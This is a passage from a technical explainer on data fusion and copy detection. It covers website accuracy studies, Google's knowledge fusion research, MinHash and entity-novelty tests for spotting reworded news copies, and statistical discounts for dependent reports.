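A system that retrieves 20 documents to answer a question has only 190 pairs to compare. With 100 shared items per pair and five rounds, it makes 95,000 comparisons, which take about a hundredth of a second at the speed assumed earlier. The 2.14 billion pages in the August collection, by contrast, form more than two quintillion pairs.

But the small set has too little data for the Bayesian test. Twenty pages about the engineer may have only the birthplace in common, and that is the claim in doubt. The test requires a record of how the same sources agreed and erred on other items, which a developer has to gather in advance from a much larger collection. It makes sense to run the candidate search and the Bayesian test on the corpus beforehand, store the probabilities for the pairs tested, and look up the 190 pairs when a question arrives. With so few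 documents, the system can also make comparisons that would be far too slow for a whole corpus, such as having a language model read each pair side by side.

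## What the fusion of facts extracted from the web showed

Researchers ran the largest trials of these methods between 2012 and 2015, first on tables from websites and then on facts that programs had extracted from billions of pages. They measured how much copying distorts results on real sites. They also found that when a program misreads a page, the error looks like a mistake on the page itself, a problem that was mostly hidden in the bookstore data.

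### Stock prices and flight times

*Truth Finding on the Deep Web* examined two subjects on which the researchers expected websites to be accurate. Every weekday in July 2011, they collected 16 details, such as price and dividend, for 1,000 stocks from 55 websites. Every day in December 2011, they collected six details, such as departure time and gate, for 1,200 flights from 38 websites.

On the days the researchers examined closely, the sites disagreed about 83% of the stock items and 39% of the flight items. Some of the disagreement arose because sites defined the same item differently. For example, one site listed a yearly dividend where another listed a quarterly one, and some sites reported when a plane took off while others reported when it left the gate. One stock site had not updated its data for five weeks. To score the methods, the researchers used the airlines' own websites for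 flights and a vote among five well-known financial sites for stocks, so the reference answers for stocks are only as accurate as those five sites.

Much of the copying was visible. Some sites displayed a partner's logo, and others redirected searches to another site or embedded its search form.

| Data | Sites in the group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 11 | 92% |
| Stocks | 2 | 75% |
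| Flights | 5 | 71% |
| Flights | 4 | 53% |
| Flights | 3 | 92% |
| Flights | 2 | 93% |
| Flights | 2 | 61% |

When the researchers kept one site from each group of sites that copied each other and took a plain vote, the share of correct values rose from 90.8% to 92.3% for stocks and from 86.4% to 92.7% for flights. Flights gained more because the sites there had mostly copied bad data. Even when more than half of the sites agreed on a value, it was right only 88% of the time for flights, compared with 98% for stocks.

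The researchers then compared 15 fusion methods with plain voting. They ran each method twice, first letting it estimate each site's accuracy and then supplying accuracies they had measured. In the second run they also gave the copy-detection method the groups of sites that copied. The table shows the percentage of correct values for five of the methods.

| Method | Stocks, estimated | Stocks, supplied | Flights, estimated | Flights, supplied |
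|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain voting | 90.8 | | 86.4 | |
| TruthFinder | 91.1 | 92.3 | 79.3 | 95.7 |
| Accuracy-weighted votes | 89.9 | 91.0 | 86.8 | 91.0 |
| Accuracy-weighted, allowing for popular errors | 89.2 | 90.9 | 92.5 | 95.8 |
| Separate accuracy for each kind of detail | 93.0 | 94.8 | 83.3 | 95.2 |
| Copy detection | 89.2 | 95.8 | 94.3 | 96.0 |

On the flight data, 11 of the 15 methods did worse than plain voting when they had to estimate the sites' accuracy, and all 15 did better than voting when they didn't have to. Groups of copiers had outvoted the accurate sites and so received high accuracy scores, as Sites 3 and 4 did in the five-researcher example. Copy detection corrected this and got 98.7% of the flight values right over the whole month, compared with 88.7% for voting.

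On the stock data, the method that discounts copied sources got 88.4% right over the month, against 92.2% for voting, because it treated nearly correct numbers as shared errors and so detected copying that wasn't there. But it was the best method on both datasets when given the correct source accuracies and copying groups, so the discount itself seems sound.

The method that allows for popular errors estimates from the data how common each wrong value is, without comparing pairs of sites. In the earlier example, three sites with an accuracy of 0.6 give Geneva and one with an accuracy of 0.9 gives Lyon. The method accounts for the chance that Geneva is a common error, so each vote loses its ln n term and Lyon gets a probability of about 0.7, roughly what it got with the copying discount. The drawback is that three sites that checked separately lose the same amount.

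Adding sources did not always help. When the researchers added sites one by one, starting with those that supplied the most correct values, most methods did best with the first five stock sites or the first nine flight sites and got worse after that.

### Programs that misread pages

Stock and flight sites present their data in tables, but most websites don't, so a program has to find the claims first. In *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) worked with 1.6 billion different claims that 12 programs at Google had extracted from more than a billion pages by October 2013. Each claim consists of a person or thing, an attribute and a value, such as (Tom Cruise, date of birth, 3 July 1962). To extract a claim, a program has to pick out the right words, decide which person or thing they refer to, and match the statement to a known attribute.

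Only about 30% of the claims the programs extracted were true, and the figure for single programs ranged from 9% to 78%. The researchers looked up 25 false claims and found only one of them on the page it supposedly came from. In the others, a program had, for instance, taken part of an album's title for the artist, confused the musical *Les Misérables* with the novel, or recorded a book's author as its editor. How accurate a page seemed also depended on which program had processed it, and on an average page the accuracy of the best and worst programs differed by 32 percentage points.

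The researchers judged whether claims were true by comparing them with Freebase, a large public database of facts that people had checked. They counted a claim as false if Freebase had a different value for the same item, and left it out if Freebase had no value. This labeled 40% of the claims.

Data fusion normally works on a grid of sources and items, and the extraction program adds a third dimension. At first the researchers treated every combination of a program and a page as a separate source, so a program that misread a common phrase on a thousand pages counted as a thousand agreeing sources. Claims with 1,000 such sources were true only about 75% of the time, although a thousand independent, reasonably accurate sources should make a claim nearly certain. Among claims with equally many sources, those extracted by at least eight programs were on average 70% more accurate than those extracted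 by only one.

The probabilities were nevertheless fairly accurate after adjustments such as grouping pages by website and using Freebase to set the starting accuracies. Claims given a probability above 0.9 were true 94% of the time, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 were true 60% of the time. Claims below 0.1 were still true 20% of the time, mainly because the method allowed each item only one true value. Plain voting was much worse. It gave a claim a probability of 1 when every source for the item agreed, but only 56% of those claims were true.

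The researchers also checked 20 claims that had received a probability of 1 but contradicted Freebase. Eight were misreadings that one or two programs had repeated on many pages. Ten were not really errors, for example because Freebase was incomplete, so the 94% is probably too low. In one case Freebase was wrong. The last claim appeared on many pages, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it was true or a falsehood that had spread.

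### A layered model

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong and colleagues separate the two kinds of error by estimating first what each page states and then whether it is true. In their example, five programs look for Barack Obama's nationality on eight pages. A dash means that the page states no nationality or that the program found none.

| Page | Page states | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Program 4 | Program 5 |
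|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | USA | USA | USA | USA | USA | Kenya |
| 2 | USA | USA | USA | USA | N. America | – |
| 3 | USA | USA | – | USA | N. America | – |
| 4 | USA | USA | – | USA | Kenya | – |
| 5 | Kenya | Kenya | Kenya | Kenya | Kenya | Kenya |
| 6 | Kenya | Kenya | – | Kenya | USA | – |
| 7 | – | – | – | Kenya | – | Kenya |
| 8 | – | – | – | – | – | Kenya |

Counting each pair of extraction program and page as a separate source gives 12 votes for the USA and 12 for Kenya, even though four pages state the USA and only two state Kenya.

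The layered model describes each program with two numbers. R is the probability that it extracts a claim that is on the page, and Q is the probability that it extracts one that isn't. To judge whether a page makes a claim, the model adds up a score for every program:

if the program extracted the claim: ln(R / Q)

if it did not: ln((1 − R) / (1 − Q))

| Program | R | Q | Score if it extracted the claim | Score if it did not |
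|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.6 | −4.6 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 3.9 | −0.7 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 2.8 | −4.5 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.4 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |

Program 5 is as likely to report a claim that isn't on the page as one that is, so its output doesn't affect the total. Four programs found "USA" on page 1, for a total of 11.7. If the starting probability is one half, the page almost certainly states it. On page 6 only Program 4 found "USA". Because Programs 1, 2 and 3 did not find it, the total is −9.4, and Program 4 almost certainly misread the page. For "Kenya" on page 7 the total is −2.65, which gives a probability of 0.07 that the page states it.

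The second step is the usual accuracy-weighted vote, but with pages as the voters. If every page has an accuracy of 0.6 and there are ten wrong values, each has 2.7 votes. The USA gets 10.8 votes from four pages and Kenya 5.4 from two, so the probability of the USA is 0.995. The model then updates the accuracy of each page:

accuracy = the sum of P(page makes the claim) × P(claim is true), divided by the sum of P(page makes the claim)

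The model credits Page 1 for the USA and does not penalize it for the "Kenya" that Program 5 reported. It also re-estimates R and Q for each program, then repeats all the steps.

In simulations, adding more extraction programs made the older method's estimates of source accuracy worse, while the layered model's stayed about the same. On 2.8 billion claims from Google's data, the average squared error of the probabilities was 0.131 with the older method and 0.105 with the layered model. Starting from Freebase labels lowered the layered model's error to 0.054, although this figure is probably too low because the scoring seems to use the same labels. The older method with those labels reached 0.063, so the labels helped more than the extra layer did.

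The first step adds up the programs' scores as if each program erred independently, so if Programs 1 and 3 share a faulty component, it counts one misreading of a page twice.

### Copying between websites was left out

None of the three Google projects modelled copying between websites, mainly because comparing every pair of sources would have taken too much computation. Dong and colleagues give another reason in *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion*. A copy detector would have to rely on what the programs had extracted, so if the programs misread two sites in the same way, it could wrongly conclude that one site had copied the other's mistake. Dong and colleagues used the popular-error method instead, partly because it had worked well on copied data.

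*Knowledge Vault* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014) describes a related system with simpler safeguards. It removed duplicate sources and counted each web domain once, so two pages on the same blogging site that gave Obama's birthplace as Kenya counted as one source. To reduce the influence of very commonly stated facts, it also used the square root of the number of sources, so a claim with 10,000 sources had ten times as much input as one with 100, rather than a hundred times. The square root shrinks independent reports just as much as copies, and a copy on a new domain still counts as a new source. The researchers planned to add proper copy detection later.

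*Knowledge-Based Trust* scored the accuracy of 119 million pages and of whole websites. Dong and colleagues checked 100 sites that scored above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Most of the rest failed because their facts were trivial, such as a Hindi film site whose claims mostly stated that the films were in Hindi. Only 20 of the 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of how heavily other pages link to a page. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy.

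A developer can learn from these scores whether a site is usually right, but not whether it did any research. A site that scrapes a good encyclopedia would get an excellent score, and the vote would then count the encyclopedia twice.

### What became of the trust scores

Google was not using Knowledge-Based Trust in its search rankings in March 2015. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2015) reported that Google's John Mueller said it was only a research paper. An exhibit that the US Department of Justice later published from its antitrust case describes a quality score that depends largely on the site rather than the search, and PPC Land's *Google court ruling reveals quality signals derived from webpage content* reports that most of Google's quality signal comes from the page itself. Neither source shows that Google scores sites by checking their facts.

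The closest later use is in featured snippets, the short answers above some search results. In 2022 Google announced that it was using a language model to check whether other "high-quality sources" agree with the highlighted answer, even if they use different words. Google didn't explain in the announcement how it would prevent copies from counting towards that agreement.

Google relied mostly on choosing good sources for its database of facts. Dong (2014), in a talk also called *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion*, said the database needed 99% accuracy, well above the 94% that fusion had reached. Dong (2023), in *Generations of Knowledge Graphs*, concludes that extraction from the whole web yielded less than the researchers had hoped. It produced about 100 million confident claims, when Google's own database already held 18 billion. The best material came from well-kept structured sources,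 and using only a few authoritative sources left fewer conflicts for data fusion to resolve. That fits the stock and flight results, but it helps less with training a language model, which needs far more text than a few authoritative sources contain.

### A language model is also an extraction program

The accuracy and copying calculations take claims as input, and today a developer would probably use a language model to extract them from prose. Current models read much better than Google's programs did in 2013, so misreadings may no longer account for 24 out of 25 false claims. But if the same model reads every page, it will tend to repeat its mistakes wherever the same phrasing or ambiguous name appears.

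Even a few repeated misreadings could mislead a copy detector. Suppose two independent sites report the same five items correctly, but the model misreads two of them in the same way on both sites. With the figures used earlier (an accuracy of 0.8, a copying rate of 0.8 and ten false values), the evidence for copying is 1.2³ × 40², or about 2,800 to 1. The program would then discount one site's vote on the other three items too, even though the sites reported them correctly and independently.

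Having several models read each page should help if they make different mistakes. Among the 66 pairs of programs in the Google study, about half seemed independent and 40% agreed less often than they would by chance. But Dong and colleagues warn that even these programs could make the same errors, because many used the same component to decide which person or thing a name referred to. Language models trained on largely the same web text may well confuse the same two people, so when three models agree on a reading, they shouldn't automatically be counted as three independent sources of evidence for it.

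A developer may also count background knowledge more than once. *Knowledge Vault* combined the extracted claims with predictions from patterns in Freebase, which raised the number of claims with a probability of at least 0.9 from 100 million to 271 million. For example, two indirect statements on the web gave a probability of only 0.14 that the hockey player Barry Richter had attended the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Adding the fact that he grew up in Madison raised the probability to 0.61. This background knowledge increased the odds almost tenfold, but it was applied only once, at the end of the calculation. A language model may instead apply what it already believes as it reads, and record that Richter attended the university for every page that mentions him playing there. The developer would then count the same background knowledge again for each page, as if the pages had supplied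 it.

It therefore makes sense to store the passage behind each claim and the model that read it, and to check a sample by hand to estimate how often the model misses or invents claims. It also makes sense to reread the passages behind shared errors before counting those errors as evidence of copying. Two sites seldom share many errors, so this should take little work even for a large collection.

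## Recognising copies in ordinary prose

The copy detectors described so far compare tables, but most sources publish articles. A program must first extract the claims from each article, then recognise that "a native of Lyon" and "born in Lyon" give the same birthplace. Even if it does this perfectly, two outlets may have covered only a handful of the same people and events, which leaves too few shared mistakes for the Bayesian test. The program can't rely on citations to reveal copying either. *What's in the News?* (2025) notes that articles typically contain none, although much of their information comes from earlier articles, news agencies or press releases.

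The wording of prose can provide evidence of copying that tables lack. Two reporters who independently establish that an engineer was born in Lyon will both name Lyon, but they are unlikely to use the same twenty words. A long shared passage therefore points to copying, as a rare shared mistake does, even if everything in the passage is true. A copier can remove this evidence by rewording the claims.

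### How near-duplicate detection works

Developers usually look for shared passages with MinHash, a method they already use to remove duplicates from training text. The program first cuts each article into overlapping sequences of words, called shingles, and measures how many of them two articles share:

J(A, B) = number of shingles in both articles / number of shingles in at least one of them

Changing one word in the middle of a 400-word article replaces five of its 396 five-word shingles and lowers its Jaccard similarity to the original from 1 to 0.975. Light editing therefore leaves the similarity high, while thorough rewording brings it close to zero.

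Comparing full sets of shingles for every pair would take too long, so the program gives each article a short signature. It runs the article's shingles through a hash function, which turns each one into an effectively random number, and keeps the smallest. The smallest number across both articles is equally likely to come from any of their shingles, and the two minimums match only if that number comes from a shingle that both articles contain. The probability of a match is therefore J. Repeating this with 64 hash functions gives each article a signature of 64 numbers, and the share of positions where two signatures match is an estimate of J. Its standard error is √(J(1 − J)/64), or about 0.06 when J is 0.5.

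Next, the program divides each signature into b bands of r numbers and puts articles with an identical band into the same bucket. Only articles that share a bucket become candidates:

P(candidate) = 1 − (1 − J^r)^b

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a collection of old Polish texts, uses 8 bands of 8 numbers. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a collection of Somali web pages, uses 16 bands of 4. The formula gives very different results for the two.

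| Similarity of the pair | Chance of becoming a candidate, 8 bands of 8 | 16 bands of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0005 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | over 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |

The first setting misses nearly a quarter of pairs with a similarity of 0.8. The second finds almost all of them but also produces many weak matches, which the program has to check and reject. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that an exact check of the candidates removes false matches but cannot recover pairs that never became candidates.

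Finally, the program joins the matching pairs into copy chains. If A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one chain, even if A and C have little in common. A single false match can therefore merge two unrelated chains. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022) describes a remedy called community detection, which splits a group where only a few links connect its parts.

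### Copying in 200,000 news articles

Metales and colleagues applied this method to CC-News, a public collection of news articles. Their sample, about 28% of the collection, covered 6,877 outlets from 2017 to 2019. They compared the first 2,000 characters of each article and linked pairs from different outlets with an estimated similarity of at least 0.6. They found that 18.9% of articles had a near-copy at another outlet, and these articles formed 12,243 chains. Most chains (7,550) involved only two outlets, but 165 involved more than ten. Comparing full texts raised the share of linked articles only slightly, to 19.4%.

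False merging was rare. Only 5% of chains with three or more articles contained a pair below the 0.6 threshold, and 98% of the articles in these chains were direct near-copies of the earliest one.

To find out what kind of copying the program had detected, the researchers labelled 150 of the linked pairs.

| Relation between the two articles | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same news agency story | 52 |
| Content shared between outlets with one owner | 40 |
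| Other licensed content, such as syndicated columns | 22 |
| Same press release | 8 |
| Another outlet's article, republished by an aggregator | 1 |
| False match | 27 |

Most of the real copying was ordinary business between agencies, their clients and sister papers, so discounting it implies no wrongdoing. All 27 false matches came from boilerplate such as login pages, paywall notices and report templates. When the researchers deleted every line that occurred in at least 20 articles, the program still linked 119 of the 150 pairs, and 116 of those were real. This raised the share of correct matches from 82% to 97% but lost seven real ones. An AI assistant drafted the labels for real and false matches and could see the similarity scores, which is a weakness. But two of the authors later labelled 100 pairs without seeing the scores or the drafts, and they always agreed with each other on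 whether a pair was dependent.

### Copies in new words

Metales and colleagues also made copies of 200 articles to test which ones the program would detect. For the first set, they edited the articles as a client newspaper might, removing the agency credit, the first line and the last 30% of the text. The program linked 92% of these to their originals. For the second set, they asked phi4 to retell each story in its own words while keeping every fact, name and number. The program linked none of these 200 rewrites, whose median similarity to the originals was 0.04. It also linked none of the rewrites by Llama 3.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

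Journalists were rewording agency copy long before language models could. In *METER*, Clough, Gaizauskas and colleagues (2002) compared British newspaper stories with the Press Association reports behind them. In one pair, the agency wrote that a driver "ran into" the Queen Mother's official Daimler, and the newspaper wrote that the driver "ploughed into" her "limo". Trained journalists judged that 300 of 944 stories came entirely from agency copy, 206 not at all, and 438, the largest group, partly. The best program scored an average of 0.66 out of 1 when sorting court stories into these three groups, where chance would give 0.33. It scored 0.93 without the partly derived stories, which were the hardest to classify. In *Rewrite the News*, Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) found something similar at the Slovenian Press Agency, where only 4.4% of the matches between its English articles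 and foreign agency reports paired one sentence with one other. The rest involved material spread across several sentences or merged.

### Counting new names and figures

A rewrite usually keeps the names and numbers of the original, while a reporter who investigates separately tends to find another witness or another figure. Metales and colleagues turned this into a test, which they call entity novelty. A standard language-processing program lists the named entities in each article, such as people, places, organisations, dates and amounts. For an earlier report o and a later report r,

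N(r given o) = number of entities in r that are not in o / number of entities in r

If N is below 0.4, the test treats the later report as a copy. The researchers also counted quotations as entities, but this didn't improve the results.

Suppose a news agency reports: "Police closed the Lyon ring road on Monday after a lorry carrying 12 tonnes of paint overturned." Two more reports follow.

| Later report | Five-word shingles shared with the agency | Text similarity | New entities | Novelty |
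|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite: "A lorry with 12 tonnes of paint on board tipped over on Monday, so police shut the Lyon ring road." | 0 of 29 | 0 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Separate report: "Marie Durand watched the lorry overturn on the Lyon ring road on Monday and called firefighters, who took six hours to clear it." | 2 of 30 | 0.07 | 2 of 4 (Marie Durand, six hours) | 0.5 |

Text similarity ranks these two in the wrong order, because the separate report happens to contain the phrase "the Lyon ring road on Monday". The novelty test classifies both correctly. But it would fail on a third newspaper that took its whole account of the accident from the agency and added the mayor's name, a diversion route and a reopening date. Three of its six entities would be new, so it would also score 0.5 and pass as independent.

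The test also missed most same-source pairs among real articles. After fixing the threshold, the researchers collected 250 pairs of reports that seemed to cover the same event and had a text similarity below 0.2. Two of them labelled the pairs without seeing any scores and agreed on 225. The test wrongly flagged only 1 of the 100 independent pairs, but it caught only 11 of the 63 same-source pairs, or 17%. The median novelty was 0.57 for same-source pairs and 0.68 for independent ones, so the two groups overlap heavily.

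The test did far better on rewrites by language models, catching 91% of phi4's, 90% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 81% of Llama 3.2's. Against the 100 independent pairs, the AUC, which is the probability that the test ranks a random copy as more copy-like than a random independent report, was 0.98 or 0.99 for all three models. Random guessing would give 0.5, and the maximum is 1. These figures somewhat overstate how well the test works, because the models were instructed to keep every name and number.

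A test that compares entities also ignores what the reports claim about them. "The minister confirmed the sale" and "the minister denied the sale" contain the same entities, so the test could treat a contradiction as a copy.

### Word weights and embeddings

Metales and colleagues compared their test with standard similarity measures. TF-IDF compares the words in two articles regardless of order, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The last column shows how many of phi4's rewrites each method caught at a threshold that flagged 5% of a separate, automatically chosen set of comparison reports.

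| Method | AUC, rewrites against independent reports | Rewrites caught |
|---|---|---|
| Five-word shingles | 0.92 | 6% |
| TF-IDF | 0.98 | 64% |
| Gemini embedding | 0.97 | 61% |
| GTE-large embedding | 0.94 | 75% |
| Entity novelty | 0.98 | 91% |

TF-IDF and the Gemini embedding were statistically indistinguishable from entity novelty by AUC. TF-IDF probably does well because it weights rare words heavily, and names and unusual figures are rare. Embeddings measure meaning, which is a drawback because two independent reports of one event mean much the same thing.

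On the 63 natural same-source pairs, the order was almost reversed. Shingles had an AUC of 0.90 and TF-IDF 0.80, while the embeddings reached at most 0.76 and entity novelty about 0.6. Some journalists keep a few long passages from the agency and add names of their own, which preserves shared shingles and raises novelty. The usual threshold of 0.6 would miss all 63 pairs. A much lower one would produce too many false matches across a whole corpus, but it might work on pairs already known to be about the same event.

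Training an embedding model specifically to find copies also helps. Silcock and colleagues collected 27,210 American newspaper articles from 1920 to 1977 and used 14,211 of them, from 1930 and 1974, as a test set. Copies of the same article in the test set shared only 23% of their five-word shingles on average, because editors had shortened them and scanning software had misread letters. MinHash scored 73.7 and the trained model 91.5, on a scale where 100 means grouping the articles exactly as the human labellers did and 0 means chance. The model processed ten million articles in under twelve hours on one graphics card. It was trained to match copies despite cuts and scanning errors, so it may do less well on deliberate rewording.

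### Credits, owners and timing

Metales and colleagues suggest that better detectors should also use agency credits, ownership, timing and shared errors, but they tested none of these. Other researchers have studied the first three in news, though mostly for other purposes.

An agency credit is good evidence that articles share an origin. *The Production of Information in an Online World* (Cagé, Hervé and Viaud, 2017) examined everything that 86 French news outlets published online in 2013. Fewer than 5% of the articles that copied text from a competitor named it, however much they copied. When the researchers included text from news agencies, the share that gave credit rose with the amount copied, from 4% of articles with little copied text to 32% of those with the most. A missing credit is therefore very weak evidence that an article is independent. Developers also need to read the credits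 before they remove boilerplate, because a standard credit line appears in far more than 20 articles and could be removed too.

*Who Owns the Online Media?* (Matter and Widmer, 2026) traced the owners of news sites in ten countries through domain registrations and a company database. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the events that two outlets covered averaged 0.42 if they had the same owner and 0.04 if they didn't. For pairs whose ownership changed between 2020 and 2023, the overlap was 0.33 higher while they shared an owner. Excluding one restructuring of 102 American local outlets reduces that difference to 0.18. The study measured whether outlets covered the same events, which they can do without copying. It also missed many owners, finding them for almost 40% of the American sites and 90% of the German ones.

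Speed is a fairly weak clue to copying. In half of the French news events, a second outlet followed the first within 22 minutes, and in a quarter within about four. Cagé and colleagues found that the fastest twentieth of articles averaged 26% original text and the slowest twentieth 40%, so even the slowest were mostly copied.

Dates are more useful for ruling out copying. Kuntur and colleagues used embeddings to match sentences in the Slovenian agency's articles with foreign reports from the same day and found 8,432 pairs. In 4,428 of them, the agency had created its article before the supposed source arrived. *SciLander* (2022) uses publication dates to decide which of two near-identical articles is the copy. But the first outlet to publish may be repeating a press release. Cagé and colleagues judged that 84.5% of their events started from public information, such as a government announcement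 or a sports result.

As for shared errors, the tests described earlier used tables, not prose.

### What each mistake costs

If the detector misses a copy, the copy counts as a new source. In the earlier example with eleven possible birthplaces, a second independent report raises the probability of a town from 0.65 to 0.97, and a missed copy does the same without adding any evidence. If the detector wrongly merges reports from two people who checked the birthplace separately, the probability stays at 0.65 when it should rise to 0.97.

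The more copies there are, the more likely a detector is to miss at least one. If a detector catches 92% of copies and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of ten copies is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. Someone spreading a false claim can therefore gain by publishing more copies.

The misses may cluster around certain articles, which helps. Metales and colleagues had phi4 rewrite each of 20 articles ten times, and compared each rewrite with the original and with every copy they had already linked to it. The novelty test missed 6% of the rewrites. If the misses had been independent, 46% of the groups of ten would have contained at least one, but only 15% did. Whether the test misses a copy seems to depend more on the original article than on the particular rewrite, although 20 articles and one model are limited evidence.

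Wrong merges do the most harm to claims with few sources, because the lost confirmation may be the only one. A false link between two chains also makes all the articles in both count as a single report. Raising the novelty threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 would have caught 19 of the 63 same-source pairs instead of 11, and wrongly merged 5 of the 100 independent pairs instead of 1. That may be worthwhile for breaking news, where many outlets repeat the same agency story, but probably not for an obscure birthplace that only two people have checked.

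## How much weight a dependent report should keep

After a detector links two reports, a developer still has to choose how much weight to give the second. An exact copy adds nothing, but most linked reports are only partly dependent. A newspaper may take most of a story from an agency and phone one witness itself. Two clerks who read the same parish register can make different mistakes, so a second reading sometimes exposes an error in the first. The copy-detection program of Dong and colleagues accounts for partial dependence by counting a fraction of a copier's vote. Statisticians have worked out what the fraction should be when the strength of the dependence is known.

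### The effective number of independent reports

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied sources that each estimate a number, such as next year's sales. Their main case assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Suppose the errors of k sources all have the same variance v (the average squared error), and every pair of errors has a correlation of r, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. The average of the k estimates then has an error variance of

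v × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The average of n independent estimates has an error variance of v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent reports:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

| Correlation of errors | 2 reports | 3 reports | 10 reports | 100 reports | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 2.50 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.54 | 1.88 | 2.70 | 3.26 | 3.33 |
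| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.36 | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Averaging removes the errors that differ between sources but not the error they share, so the effective number of independent reports can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between the reports' errors. Two independent reports are therefore worth more than any number of reports correlated at 0.6. With many reports, even a weak correlation matters. A correlation of 0.05 would be hard to notice in a small sample, yet it makes a hundred reports worth only about 17 independent ones.

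Human experts often agree closely enough for this to matter. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) describe a study in which 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. If their errors were as correlated as their forecasts, the 13 forecasts together would be as informative as 1.6 independent ones. The real figure is probably higher, because good forecasts also correlate by tracking the truth. Broomell and Budescu also cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling.

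Bara tested the formula on a small language model, which read short, somewhat inaccurate memos about invented companies and worked out each company's revenue. When Bara combined 32 readings of one memo as if they were independent, the 95% intervals contained the true revenue only 26% of the time, compared with 94% for a single reading. If the model's misreadings had been unrelated, the errors would have had a correlation of 0.33 and the 32 readings would have been worth 2.8 independent ones. But the model tended to repeat its mistakes, which raised the correlation to 0.81 and lowered the value of the 32 readings to 1.2 independent ones. Intervals that accounted for this higher correlation contained the true revenue 94% to 95% of the time. When each of 16 readings came from a different memo, treating them as independent worked as well as the method that tracked their origins.

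### An exact answer for yes-or-no claims

The formula is exact only for numerical estimates with normal, equally correlated errors. A reported birthplace is either right or wrong, so it needs a separate calculation. Shao and colleagues built test problems for this case. In each problem, the hidden answer has two possible values, and two sources issue three reports each.

It helps to think of each source as a parish register that gives the engineer's birthplace as either Lyon or Geneva, with three clerks who each report what they read there. The register is right with probability a, and a clerk misreads it with probability e. A single report is therefore right with probability

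a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Shao and colleagues fixed this at 0.65 and varied the share of the error that came from the register rather than the clerks. The dependence is the correlation between whether one clerk's report is right and whether another's is. The last column assumes that Lyon and Geneva were equally likely at the start.

| Dependence | Register is right | Clerk misreads | Worth of three agreeing reports | Probability of Lyon if all three say Lyon |
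|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 3 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 75% | 20% | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 69% | 10% | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 1 | 0.65 |

In the first row, the register is always right and the clerks make mistakes separately, so their reports are independent even though they share a source. In the last row, the clerks copy perfectly and every error comes from the register.

The 1.70 comes from comparing how probable three reports of Lyon are if Lyon is true and if Geneva is true. All three clerks can report Lyon because the register lists Lyon and they all read it correctly, or because it lists Geneva and they all misread it. If Lyon is true, the probability that all three report Lyon is 0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³, or 0.387. If Geneva is true, it is 0.251 × 0.801³ + 0.749 × 0.199³, or 0.135. The ratio is 2.87, which adds 1.05 to the log-odds. One 65% report adds 0.62, so the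 three together count as 1.05/0.62, or 1.70, independent reports.

Most of the extra value comes from the second report. At a dependence of 0.3, the second report adds as much as 0.53 of an independent report, and the third adds 0.18. At 0.6, they add 0.24 and 0.03. The formula for numerical estimates gives the three reports a combined value of 1.88 independent reports at a dependence of 0.3 and 1.36 at 0.6, which is slightly too high but close enough for rough work.

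If the three clerks split two to one, their reports together count as exactly one report for the majority's town, at every level of dependence below 1, because the dissenting report cancels one of the other two.

### Comparing the discount rules

Because every problem has an exact answer, Shao and colleagues could score simple rules without running a language model. Their measure, mismatch, is the average squared difference between the probability a rule gives and the exact probability across all the problems. A mismatch of 0.0447 corresponds to a typical error of about 21 percentage points, and one of 0.0012 to about 3.5.

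| Rule | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report in full | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
| Count only each source's earliest report | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
| Count each source's majority as one report | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |
| Remove identically worded reports | 0.0343 | 0.0258 | 0.0233 | 0.0182 |
| Overlap discount | 0.0418 | 0.0228 | 0.0131 | 0.0043 |

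Counting each source once is exact when its reports are pure copies, because later copies contain nothing new. When dependence is any lower, this method discards evidence. At a dependence of 0, for example, it counts three independent reports as one.

The majority rule does better than the earliest-report rule because it counts a source split two to one as one report, which is exactly what the split is worth. The earliest report comes from the minority a third of the time, so the earliest-report rule counts such a source, on average, as only a third of a report for the majority's side. Taking the earliest report would be even riskier on the web, where someone with a false claim can try to publish first.

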